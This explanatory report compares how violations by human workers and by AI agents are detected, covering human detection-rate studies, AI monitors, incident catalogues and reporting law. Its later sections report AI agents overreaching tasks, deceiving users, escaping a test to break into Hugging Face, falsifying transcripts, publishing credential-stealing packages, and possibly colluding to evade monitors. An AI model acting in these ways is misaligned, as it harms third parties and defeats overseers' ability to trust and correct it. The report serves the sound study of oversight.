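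Imai and colleagues also question what counts as an error. The Wisconsin analysis treats cash bail as correct if the person would have been arrested again after release without payment. But some people would be arrested again either way, so bail does nothing to prevent the crime. For others, bail might itself lead to a crime they would not otherwise have committed. Counting those decisions as errors requires an estimate of what would happen under both choices. To get one, the Utah team had to make the stronger assumption that the files they obtained contained everything that influenced both the judges' decisions and the later arrests.

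### What reviewers are asked

Even when all the facts are visible, the number of violations counted depends on what labelers are asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four made-up rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and a policy for online comments. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 people label each item under each set of instructions.

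One group of labellers answered only questions about features, such as whether a dog was large or looked aggressive. The researchers counted a violation if a labeller saw any of the three features that a rule banned. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. The two methods should logically give the same answer, since the rule bans only those features.

Labels from people who described features showed more violations under all four rules than labels from people who judged violations directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what the features were for did not remove the gap. The researchers suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation, but the experiment did not test this. They also trained AI models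 on both sets of labels, and the models trained on descriptions of features found violations too often.

An employer could easily introduce this bias when comparing an AI agent with employees. Suppose software searches the agent's logs for listed events, such as opening a file outside the assigned project, and counts each one as a violation. When an employee opens the same file, a manager asks whether she broke the access policy and decides she had a good reason. The agent then gets a worse record for the same act. Either method could be reasonable, but the employer has to use the same one for both.

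People may also disagree about the standard itself. *Judge AI* (2026) repeats earlier experiments on human judges with a language model in their place. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges had, so it made fewer errors if the standard is the text of the law. The study leaves open whether that made it a better judge. If judges should sometimes depart from the text to reach a just result, some of the human judges' departures were correct, and the model may have erred by not making them.

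### Severity and intent

A single error rate treats a $60 underpayment the same as a lost month of benefits. To separate them, a reviewer can grade each violation by severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes such a scale for AI agents that attackers try to misuse:

| Level | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing harmful |
| 1 | Attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
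| 2 | Completed a reversible action affecting only the current user |
| 3 | Completed an irreversible action affecting only the current user |
| 4 | Affected another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | Gained or granted extra access |
| 6 | Completed a chain of harmful actions that grew more serious |

Most of this scale would work for an employee too, because the grade depends on what the action did. A clerk who permanently deletes a claimant's only copy of a document gets the same grade as an agent that does so. But the order of the levels is debatable, because some irreversible deletions at level 3 are much worse than a grant of access at level 5 that nobody uses.

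Adding up grades can also mislead. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses 1,498 AI incidents rated from 0 to 5, uses only the order of the ratings because nothing shows that the steps between them are equal. Suppose the benefits agent makes 70 errors of grade 1 and 30 of grade 3, while the clerks make 140 of grade 1 and 60 of grade 2. The grades add up to 160 for the agent and 260 for the clerks, so the agent looks better. But if the three grades stand for wrong payments of $60, $100 and $900, the agent's errors come to $31,200 and the clerks' to $14,400. It is safer to report the number of violations at each grade, or to use dollar amounts where they are available.

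Written examples for each grade help reviewers apply it consistently, but a grade can still cover very different harms. The top level in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes financial losses from $100 billion to $10 trillion.

Reviewers also need to know whether to grade the harm that happened or the harm that could have happened. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) discusses a security flaw in a platform for AI agents. The flaw caused harm of grade 2 or 3, but the harm could have reached grade 4 or 5 if attackers had exploited it. If an office grades an agent's near misses by potential harm and a clerk's by actual harm, the agent will look more dangerous even when both make the same mistakes.

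Intent is harder to compare than severity. Reviewers can identify some violations from conduct alone, such as driving above the speed limit, paying a household the wrong amount, or sending a client's file to someone with no right to see it. Lying and fraud normally also depend on what the person knew or intended. An investigator can look for an employee's motive or ask the employee for an explanation. People disagree about whether AI systems have intentions in the same sense, and an AI system's explanation of its actions may not be accurate.

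A comparison can avoid much of this difficulty by describing the act instead of naming the offence. For example, "lied about testing the software" becomes "reported that a test had passed when nobody had run it". A reviewer can use the test records to check whether a programmer or an AI agent did this. Without such a definition, an office might excuse the programmer's false report as an honest mistake but count the agent's as deception, or dismiss the agent's as a glitch but discipline the programmer.

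The narrower definition leaves out intent, which matters because someone who files a false report by accident may stop once corrected, while someone who does it on purpose may hide the next one better. Reviewers can record signs of concealment, such as deleted logs or altered timestamps, as separate violations, also defined by conduct alone.

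## How much human error and misconduct goes undetected

The invented benefits office finds 10% of its clerks' errors. Measuring such a rate in real life requires checking the same work twice, once in the ordinary way and once by a more thorough method that finds what the ordinary check missed. Even a thorough check misses some violations, so the measured detection rate is usually too high. Researchers have made this comparison for several kinds of human error and misconduct, and found detection rates from about 1% to more than 70%.

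### Corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds by large US companies from 1996 to 2004. They found that detection depended more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on auditors, investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Access to information and the prospect of a reward both affected who blew the whistle. The study included only frauds that had been caught, so it couldn't show how many went undetected.

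*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen had been one of the five biggest accounting firms in the US and audited about a fifth of large public companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists were also looking for another scandal like Enron's.

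The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies had started these frauds before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, so it couldn't have deterred them. If Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to commit fraud, and if the scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, then:

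normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, some companies had to restate their past accounts for reasons other than clerical mistakes. The published totals imply that 51 of the former Andersen clients did so (14.4%), against 117 of the other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so ordinary scrutiny exposed about a third of these misstatements. The researchers repeated the calculation for three other measures of misconduct:

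| Measure | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 29% |
| Restated accounts | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

The paper's best estimate of the detection rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines only the frauds exposed by auditors and the restatements, because new auditors were most likely to find these. Shareholder lawsuits exposed fraud at 3.4% of large companies in an average year. Dividing that figure by 0.33 gives the paper's main result, that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud each year. Dividing by the 47% detection rate for lawsuits would give about 7%.

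There is fairly good evidence that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies. They did not look significantly worse on any of eight measures of fraud or fraud risk for 1998 to 2000. When the researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, by which time the special scrutiny should have faded, the gap disappeared for restatements and SEC releases. Former Andersen clients still faced more shareholder lawsuits, but the difference was not statistically significant.

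It is much less likely that the scrutiny exposed everything. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. The scandals probably also led people to look harder at every other company, so the comparison group was under more scrutiny than normal. Both problems would make the true detection rate lower than 33%, so Dyck and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound.

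But suspicion can also produce false alarms. A nervous new auditor might insist on restating accounts that another auditor would have accepted, and lawyers might be quicker to sue a company that Andersen had audited. If that happened often, some of the extra cases at former Andersen clients would not be frauds that normal scrutiny had missed, and the true detection rate could be higher than 33%. Restatements don't require intent to deceive, and the lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court established intent in those cases either.

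The small number of cases is another weakness. The figures for auditor-exposed fraud imply seven cases among former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere. If two of those seven had occurred at other companies, the estimated detection rate would have been 47% rather than 29%.

Detection also seems to depend on whether anyone stands to gain from it. Among companies with less than $750 million in assets, the estimated detection rate for shareholder lawsuits falls from 47% to 29%. The researchers think this is because a small company often can't pay enough to make a lawsuit worth a lawyer's time.

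Dyck and colleagues used earlier estimates to put the average loss at 25% of a company's market value for a detected fraud and 11% for an undetected one. With two undetected frauds for every detected one, undetected frauds account for nearly half of the total cost.

### Patient harm in hospitals

Hospitals rely heavily on staff to report incidents, but the person best placed to report a mistake may be the one who made it. Reviewers can find more by reading patients' charts afterwards. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared staff reports, chart review and automated searches of discharge codes, using the records of 795 patients at three large US hospitals.

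In the chart review, trained staff searched each record for "triggers", such as an antidote, an abnormal lab result or an order to stop a drug. When they found one, they investigated whether medical care had injured the patient, and a doctor made the final check. Of the 393 injuries found by all the methods together, the chart review found 354, the discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four, or 1%.

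At one hospital, a team led by doctors also went through all the available information about the same patients. This allowed the researchers to estimate how well each method identified patients with at least one injury:

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review with triggers | 94.9% | 0% |
| Broad set of discharge codes | 46.6% | 9.9% |
| Narrow set of discharge codes | 5.8% | 1.5% |
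| Voluntary reports | 0% | 0% |

The voluntary reports didn't identify any patients, so they produced no false alarms. The broad set of codes caught far more injured patients than the narrow set, but it also flagged more uninjured ones. If care injured 100 of 300 patients, the broad set would correctly flag about 47 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 20 of the other 200.

The patients were in hospital in October 2004, and all three hospitals were referral centres with established safety programs, so the 1% may not apply to an ordinary hospital today. Even the best method in the table depends on what staff wrote down. If a nurse gave the wrong dose and recorded the right one, a reviewer reading the chart would probably not notice.

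The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) made a similar comparison nationwide. Its reviewers looked for harmful events in the charts of patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, and then asked the hospitals which of those events they had recorded. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimates that incident reports captured 14% of the events among patients discharged in October 2008. Another 25% were events that staff commonly report but had not reported, and staff did not see the remaining 61% as reportable. Staff therefore reported just over a third of the events of the kinds they normally report.

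The inspectors repeated the exercise for October 2018, when about a quarter of Medicare patients suffered harm in hospital, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. The reviewers found 299 events among 770 patients, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. The detection rate could be well below the half implied by the title of HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals had missed 49% of the events, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had definitely captured only 94 events, or 35%. The detection rate therefore lies between 35% and 51%, before allowing for sampling error.

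That is much better than 14%, but the 2008 figure covers only incident reports, while the 2018 figure also includes other surveillance systems. Hospitals had most often found the 94 events through their own reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from better ways of detecting events, and staff may be no more willing to report than before.

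Hospitals also disagreed with the inspectors about what counts as harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, calling them known complications or side effects. Another 20% of the missed events were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, and staff agreed that they should have captured 8%. If we accept the hospitals' view and exclude the events they did not consider harm, the share they definitely captured rises from 35% to about 45%.

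Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm events than temporary ones. Regulators heard about only some of the events that hospitals captured. HHS OIG found in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside bodies, and that the hospitals reported five. It also found that two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths, including one in which a patient waited five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue. A hospital's rate of harm can therefore look very different in a regulator's file than in the hospital's own records.

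These figures don't measure how often medical errors are detected. Doctors can injure a patient without breaking any standard, and the reviewers thought better care could have prevented only 43% of the events in 2018. Many errors also harm nobody, and a search for injured patients would miss them.

### Crimes that victims don't report

Police mostly learn about crimes from victims and witnesses. To count unreported crimes as well, the US government asks people in a random sample of households what crimes they have experienced. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025) estimates that there were 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older in 2024, and that police learned of 11.2 of them, or 48%.

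The share of crimes reported to police varies widely by type. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, police heard about 73% of robberies, 69% of aggravated assaults, 40% of simple assaults and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Seriousness can't explain all of the variation, since rapes and sexual assaults are among the most serious of these crimes and the least reported.

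These figures are the shares of crimes that come to the police's attention, and police may never identify the offender. This matters when comparing people with AI systems, because an unsolved burglary adds to a city's recorded crime rate but not to anyone's criminal record. An employer who looked only at job applicants' convictions would miss far more than half of their violent crimes.

The survey also misses some crimes. It can't interview murder victims, and it doesn't cover crimes against businesses. People may also forget an incident, prefer not to discuss it or not think of it as a crime. The way interviewers ask makes a large difference, as the bureau found when it tested a redesigned questionnaire alongside the old one. In *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, Truman and Tapp (2026) use the new version to estimate 28.7 violent victimizations per 1,000 people for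 2024. That is 23% more than the estimate from the old version for the same year.

The bureau warns against comparing the two sets of estimates, but the gap shows how uncertain the 48% is. If police had heard about none of the additional incidents, the share reported would have been 39%. The newest estimate, a preliminary one for 2025, is 25.7 per 1,000 people, and the bureau has not yet said what share the police heard about. Only 53% of eligible households completed interviews in 2025, and a lapse in government funding stopped the interviews in October and November.

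### Tax returns and food assistance

A tax authority usually audits the returns that look most suspicious, so the share of errors it finds there can't show how common errors are among all returns. Random audits can provide that estimate. Suppose that taxpayers file 100,000 returns and random audits find understated income on 15% of those checked, which implies about 15,000 such returns overall. If ordinary enforcement caught 900 of them, its detection rate was about 6%. Tax authorities use random audits in this way to estimate how much tax people fail to report.

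The detection rate also varies within a single tax system. Where employers report wages to the tax authority, a computer can flag an employee who declares less, but a cleaner paid in cash may leave no record for even a careful auditor to find. Random audits therefore also give only a minimum estimate of undeclared income, and that estimate is furthest below the true figure where income is easiest to hide.

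The federal quality audit of food assistance, the source of the benefits office's $56 rule, also selects cases at random. Its main result is the *payment error rate*, which is the dollars a state overpaid plus the dollars it underpaid, divided by all the benefits it issued. If a state issues $1 million, overpays some households by $60,000 and underpays others by $20,000, its payment error rate is 8%. Because this rate counts dollars, it isn't comparable with the clerks' 2%, which is a share of claims. Chohlas-Wood reports that error rates rose substantially across the country just after the pandemic and generally remain above their earlier levels, despite modest recent declines.

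The ordinary check catches much less than the audit. One state that Chohlas-Wood cites used past audit data to plan brief reviews of selected cases before payment, and projected that these reviews would reduce its payment error rate by about 25%. The state was forecasting the errors reviewers would correct, not measuring the errors they would find, but its projection suggests that they would still miss most of the money in error.

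Even the full audit misses some errors. If a household hides a job from both the caseworker and the auditor, and no other record reveals it, the auditor will count the payment as correct. The payment error rate also covers only households that receive benefits, so it leaves out wrongful denials, which may be the worst errors for a hungry family.

Measured error rates also depend on which households are included. The public version of the audit data omits households that auditors found to be ineligible, and the state error rates Chohlas-Wood calculated from it were generally a few percentage points below the official ones.

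From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits. The penalty gives states a reason to prevent errors, but also a reason to prefer auditors who find fewer of them, because the auditors who examine the cases work for the states.

### Malicious insiders

There is much less evidence on employees who deliberately abuse their position, such as by stealing data or spying for a foreign state. This gap matters because these employees are the closest human equivalent to an AI agent that misuses its access. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and write that many practices for managing insider risk have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence".

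Employers learn about insider misconduct from sources such as colleagues, managers and security software. But insiders often conceal what they do, and they know the organisation and its security arrangements. They may also have permission to open the files they steal. The access would then look routine in a log, and an investigator might need to know what the employee did with the file afterwards to recognise a violation.

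Researchers know about insiders largely from those who were caught. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their employer after joining. That may be true of all insiders, but people who take a job in order to spy have probably prepared to avoid detection, so they could be underrepresented among the known cases. Employers may also dismiss thieves quietly to avoid embarrassment, in which case researchers never learn of the theft.

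To estimate a base rate, meaning the share of employees who do this in a given period, researchers would need something like chart review. An organisation could investigate randomly chosen employees in depth, whether or not anyone suspected them. This would be expensive and intrusive, and a skilled spy might still go undetected.

The corporate fraud estimate is the nearest substitute, since executives who falsify accounts are insiders too. But it counts companies, and fraud at 10% of companies may involve only a few people at each. It also covers executives who deceive investors, while many malicious insiders harm their own employer. It therefore doesn't imply that 10% of employees are malicious, or that employers catch a third of those who are.

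### Why there is no single human detection rate

| Kind of violation or harm | Ordinary detection channel | More thorough method | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate fraud, large US companies | Auditors, employees, journalists, regulators | Scrutiny after Andersen's collapse | 33% (29% to 52%, depending on the measure) |
| Patient harm, three US hospitals, 2004 | Voluntary reports | Chart review and discharge codes | 1% |
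| Patient harm, US Medicare patients, 2008 | Incident reports | Chart review | 14% |
| Patient harm, US Medicare patients, 2018 | Incident reports and other surveillance | Chart review | 35% to 51% |
| Violent crime, US, 2024 | Reports to police | Survey of households | 48% (24% to 73%, depending on the crime) |
| Food assistance errors, one US state | Brief review before payment | Random quality audit | About 25% of error dollars corrected (projected) |
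| Tax understatement | Computer matching and targeted audits | Random audits | Varies with the type of income |
| Malicious insiders | Colleagues, managers, security software | None in general use | Unknown |

Part of the variation comes from how much the victim knows. Someone who has been robbed knows it, and may need a police report to claim on insurance. A patient who gets worse after an operation often can't tell whether the surgeon made a mistake, and a shareholder may never learn that a company's profits were false. Even victims who know may not report if doing so is painful or seems pointless, which may be why police hear about so few sexual assaults. Drivers have little reason to report a minor crash that damaged only their own car.

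Detection rates also depend on how hard organisations look for harm, so they can change even when people's behaviour does not. Hospital staff did much the same kind of work in 2018 as in 2008, but the share of harm that hospitals captured was at least twice as high once the count included record reviews and monitoring.

The rates also count different things, so their average would have no clear meaning. The fraud estimate counts companies, the hospital studies count injuries, the crime survey counts incidents and the food assistance projection counts dollars. Some of the thorough methods are also more thorough than others, so a high detection rate in the table may partly reflect a second check that missed a lot.

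Using a detection rate from another field can easily reverse a comparison with AI. In the benefits office example, the clerks' true error rate was 2% and the agent's was 1%, but the office recorded errors in only 0.2% of the clerks' claims. If the director assumed that the office catches clerks' errors as often as police hear about violent crime, the estimate of the clerks' true rate would be about 0.4%, and the agent would look worse than the clerks. With the 1% detection rate from the three hospitals, the estimate would be 20%, and the clerks would appear to make errors twenty times as often as the agent.

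## How violations by AI systems come to light

Hospital charts, fraud cases and crime surveys give detection rates for people. To compare its clerks with the AI agent, the benefits office also needs a detection rate for the agent. The example so far has used an invented rate of 80%, which assumes that the agent logs every step and that software reviews the whole log. In a real office, the log may be incomplete or only partly reviewed.

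### Logs, and whether anyone reads them

A clerk leaves behind a decision and perhaps a few notes. An AI agent can leave a record of every file it opened, every command it ran and every message it sent, often along with the reasoning it wrote down before each step. An investigator can reconstruct a suspected violation from this record without relying on anyone's memory. But the record is useless for detection until a person or a program reads it:

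detection rate = share of the work that someone reviews × share of violations there that the review finds

If the office's software reads a random 5% of the agent's sessions and finds 80% of the violations in them, the detection rate is 4%. That is lower than the clerks' 10%, even though the agent's log is complete.

Reviewing records of an AI system's actions late can be nearly as bad as not reviewing them. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, beyond anything their task required. AISI paused its riskiest tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), introduced real-time monitoring before resuming them.

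A company may also have reasons not to look for violations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that firms worried about liability can prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that they bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The argument is based on experience with cyber insurance. Extending it to AI is plausible, but this is an analogy rather than a measurement of what AI companies do.

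Some errors leave no trace in a log, such as a wrong payment to a household that hid a job. A clerk's log wouldn't show the error either, so the AI agent's fuller record doesn't help the office find errors like this.

Other errors are visible but look correct. A supervisor who skims the clerks' decisions may spot doubtful ones by their missing figures or muddled explanations. A language model often writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so its bad decisions may show none of these signs. To find them, the supervisor would have to check the facts behind each decision, which takes much longer. A skim that finds 10% of the clerks' errors could therefore find a smaller share of the agent's.

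### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

Nobody can read millions of logs, so developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. After each session, a monitor built on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads what the agent saw and did, along with its written reasoning. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor looks for behaviour that seems inconsistent with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules, and sends suspicious cases to people for review. For the more serious cases, this happens within 30 minutes.

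| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Share of internal coding traffic monitored | 99.9% |
| Sessions reviewed | Tens of millions |
| Alerts at the highest severity | None |
| Alerts at moderate severity | About 1,000 |

The behaviour OpenAI found included attempts to upload files to the public internet. It had not detected any real cases of sabotage, scheming towards a hidden goal or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The agents' usual fault was being too eager to get around restrictions to finish a task.

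If "tens of millions" means 20 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions. The true violation rate could be much lower or higher than this recorded rate. A false alarm rate of 0.005% would produce 1,000 alerts from 20 million sessions even if there were no violations. If instead every alert was a real violation and the monitor caught one in ten, there were 10,000 violations.

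The coverage figure covers only the first factor in the detection rate, the share of work reviewed. The remaining traffic comes mainly from custom or local setups and may not be typical, because people with unusual setups may be doing unusual work. At 0.1% of 20 million sessions, it would amount to 20,000 sessions. If those sessions resembled the rest, one would expect a single moderate alert among them.

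OpenAI's evidence on the second factor, the share of violations that the monitor finds, was that the monitor had flagged everything employees independently reported, as well as behaviour that nobody had reported. One reader objected that matching employee reports is a weak test, and asked how OpenAI tests the monitor against behaviour designed to escape it.

The objection is sound, as an invented example shows. Suppose agents commit 100 conspicuous violations and 100 well-hidden ones. Employees notice 30 of the conspicuous violations and none of the hidden ones, while the monitor catches all 100 conspicuous violations and 20 hidden ones. The monitor has then caught all 30 violations that employees reported, but only 120 of the 200 that occurred, or 60%. Any estimate based on the overlap between two detection channels has the same weakness if both tend to find the same easy cases.

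An OpenAI researcher replied that an agent would first have to work out how to escape the monitor. The researcher said the monitor should catch such planning in the near term, because the models' written reasoning was easy to monitor and the models seemed unable to control it. The researcher added that deliberately attacking the monitor to find its weaknesses was a high priority.

This answer is reasonable for agents that try to hide something, but it doesn't cover violations that an agent commits without planning to and that the monitor doesn't recognise. It also describes the models of early 2026. In December of that year, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

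Another reader worried that a scheming model assigned to monitor itself might not report violations by other instances of the same model. OpenAI's researcher agreed that collusion needs watching and measuring, and said that in practice several monitors, including older models, check each session. Extra monitors help most when they miss different violations. Two monitors that each catch 80% of violations will together catch 96% if their misses are unrelated, but only 80% if they miss the same ones.

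A stricter test starts from known violations. AISI has a monitor that looks for cheating in AISI's evaluations. To test it, AISI ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, and used the ones it missed to estimate its false-negative rate, which is one minus the detection rate. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The examples may also be easier to detect than average, because a person managed to spot them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

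Still, OpenAI monitors its coding agents far more closely than employers monitor almost any human programmer. An employer can log a programmer's commands, but OpenAI can also have its agents' written reasoning reviewed within half an hour. If OpenAI compared these alerts with its employees' disciplinary records, the agents would probably look worse than they are.

### Complaints and public lists

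People affected by a violation may report it, whether a person or an AI system committed it. In the benefits office, a household that gets $90 too little might complain if it can work out what it was due, but one that gets $90 too much has little reason to. Complaints therefore mostly reveal errors that hurt the people affected, and only when those people can recognise them.

Users of AI systems may also see too little to recognise the harm. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) considers chatbots that slowly make people emotionally dependent or weaken their grip on reality. A user who reads one exchange at a time can hardly notice a change that takes months, but the developer can see it in data from many users. The paper concludes that developers have a duty to know about such patterns if their users come to rely on them. A developer that could detect a pattern but didn't would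 breach this duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. If courts accepted this argument, companies would have less incentive to stay ignorant, though fiduciary law usually requires only reasonable inquiries.

Some violations reach the press, and volunteers and researchers collect the reports. The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports in October 2025. Its size depends on how hard its editors search. In a roundup covering February to April 2026, one editor describes searching news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe for incidents that earlier searches had missed, and calls the collection "always a fraction" of what happens.

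An incident database like this one counts incidents but doesn't record how much the systems were used, so it can't provide a rate on its own. Rates can be calculated for driverless cars, though, because California requires the companies that test them to report mileage and collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to check how well the database tracks what happens on the road.

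The database poorly tracked the collisions that companies reported to the state. Between January 2019 and February 2025, it recorded at most four driving incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Even allowing for delays in press coverage, the correlation never exceeded 0.20 and was not statistically significant at any delay the researchers tried.

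The number of driving incidents in the database can diverge from the number of collisions reported to the state. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the collisions it reported fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the database showed slightly more driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attributed to a surge in media coverage. Although the increase was not statistically significant, the database did not show that an entire fleet had stopped operating.

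Abraham and colleagues also calculated a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while driverless cars covered 23.4 million miles in California:

39 incidents ÷ 23.4 million miles = 1.67 incidents per million miles

The rate of recorded incidents for driverless cars is about 20% lower than the national rate for human drivers, which is about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The researchers warn against reading much into this difference, because the driverless-car database includes near misses, software faults and minor events that no human driver would report to the police. It also covers incidents from several places, while the mileage comes only from California. One entry from the period studied concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, which isn't a crash.

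These problems inflate the rate for driverless cars. But the database also misses collisions that no journalist wrote about, including some that the police might have recorded, which lowers the rate. Without knowing how large each error is, we can't tell from these two numbers which kind of driver crashes more often.

Press coverage can also work against AI by giving an incident more attention because an AI was involved. One early entry concerns an alleged collision between a Google self-driving car and a bus in California in 2016. If a person had been driving the car, the incident would probably not have made the news outside the area.

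### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a more selective list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR grades each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

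| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on three of its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| AI companies, anonymously | 2 |

Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed to produce these 44 incidents, so the catalogue can't provide a rate. It also omits some of what METR itself saw, because METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating and included only the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

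The catalogue can't be used to rank companies either. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 incidents from public documents, which could be because its models misbehave more, because it looks harder for misbehavior, or because it publishes what it finds in more detail. A company that published nothing would have no incidents in this category.

None of the agents in the catalogue took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents "if applied". But the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody caught, and an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in it. METR likewise says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't notice.

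In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, some of the agents involved had successfully falsified their own transcripts. Investigators therefore can't assume that an agent's record of its work is true.

### What the law requires companies to report

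Mandatory reporting can reveal incidents that a company would rather keep quiet. The European Union and California both require it of developers of the most advanced models. The EU has apparently delayed its broader reporting requirement for high-risk AI systems.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | In force |
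| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | Apparently postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above a threshold of training computation | A "critical safety incident" | In force |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to notify national authorities promptly of serious incidents arising from the use of their systems, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The European Commission says its aims include detecting risks early and ensuring accountability. Both sources expected the duty to start in August 2026, but they wrote before the EU amended the Act that July. The amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in listed areas of use to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so the same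 delays seem to apply to it.

Even then, many existing systems may be exempt. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system in one of the listed areas that is on the market before December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, confirms that the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But an incident counts as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects.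 On a literal reading, OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which caused no physical damage.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident. The European Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though the guidelines aren't binding. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A regulator counting reports would therefore have found only one of the two incidents. It is also unclear whether the reporting rules apply to models that a company uses only internally, because the EU AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

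California's thresholds are higher still. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Another category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the developer decides whether it does. The report can be brief. The developer has to say when the incident happened, why it meets the definition and whether the company was using the model internally, and describe the events in a few plain words. The public sees only an annual summary.

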